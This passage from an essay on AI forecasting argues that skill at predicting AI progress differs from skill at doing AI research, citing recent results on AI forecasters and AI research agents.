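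Armstrong and Sotala sensibly suggest judging an outsider's argument only on what is written down. An expert deserves some benefit of the doubt when a step is missing, since experience may fill the gap. They advise readers to imagine that someone quite different, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, had written the outsider's argument, and to see whether it becomes more or less convincing.

### Forecasting and research are different skills

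Researchers' poor record of predicting when AGI will arrive is not evidence that they lack the skill to build it. A mathematician who cannot predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis may still prove it. A good forecasting record is also weak evidence of research ability, because a person can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a line on a chart, without knowing how to train a model.

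AI agents can now be good at forecasting without being good at research. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that AI agents probably now match skilled people on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. In the same summer, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not produce an acceptable research paper. The comparison is loose because these were different systems, but forecasting questions have a definite answer and a deadline, which research questions often lack.

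Researchers do need to forecast what will happen if they try something. AI forecasters were still significantly worse at such conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discussed them. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement. At Baidu, Amodei judged that errors would keep falling if he added data, and Noam Brown judged that longer thinking would help outside poker. Both based these expectations on systems they had built, and didn't need to know when AGI would arrive.
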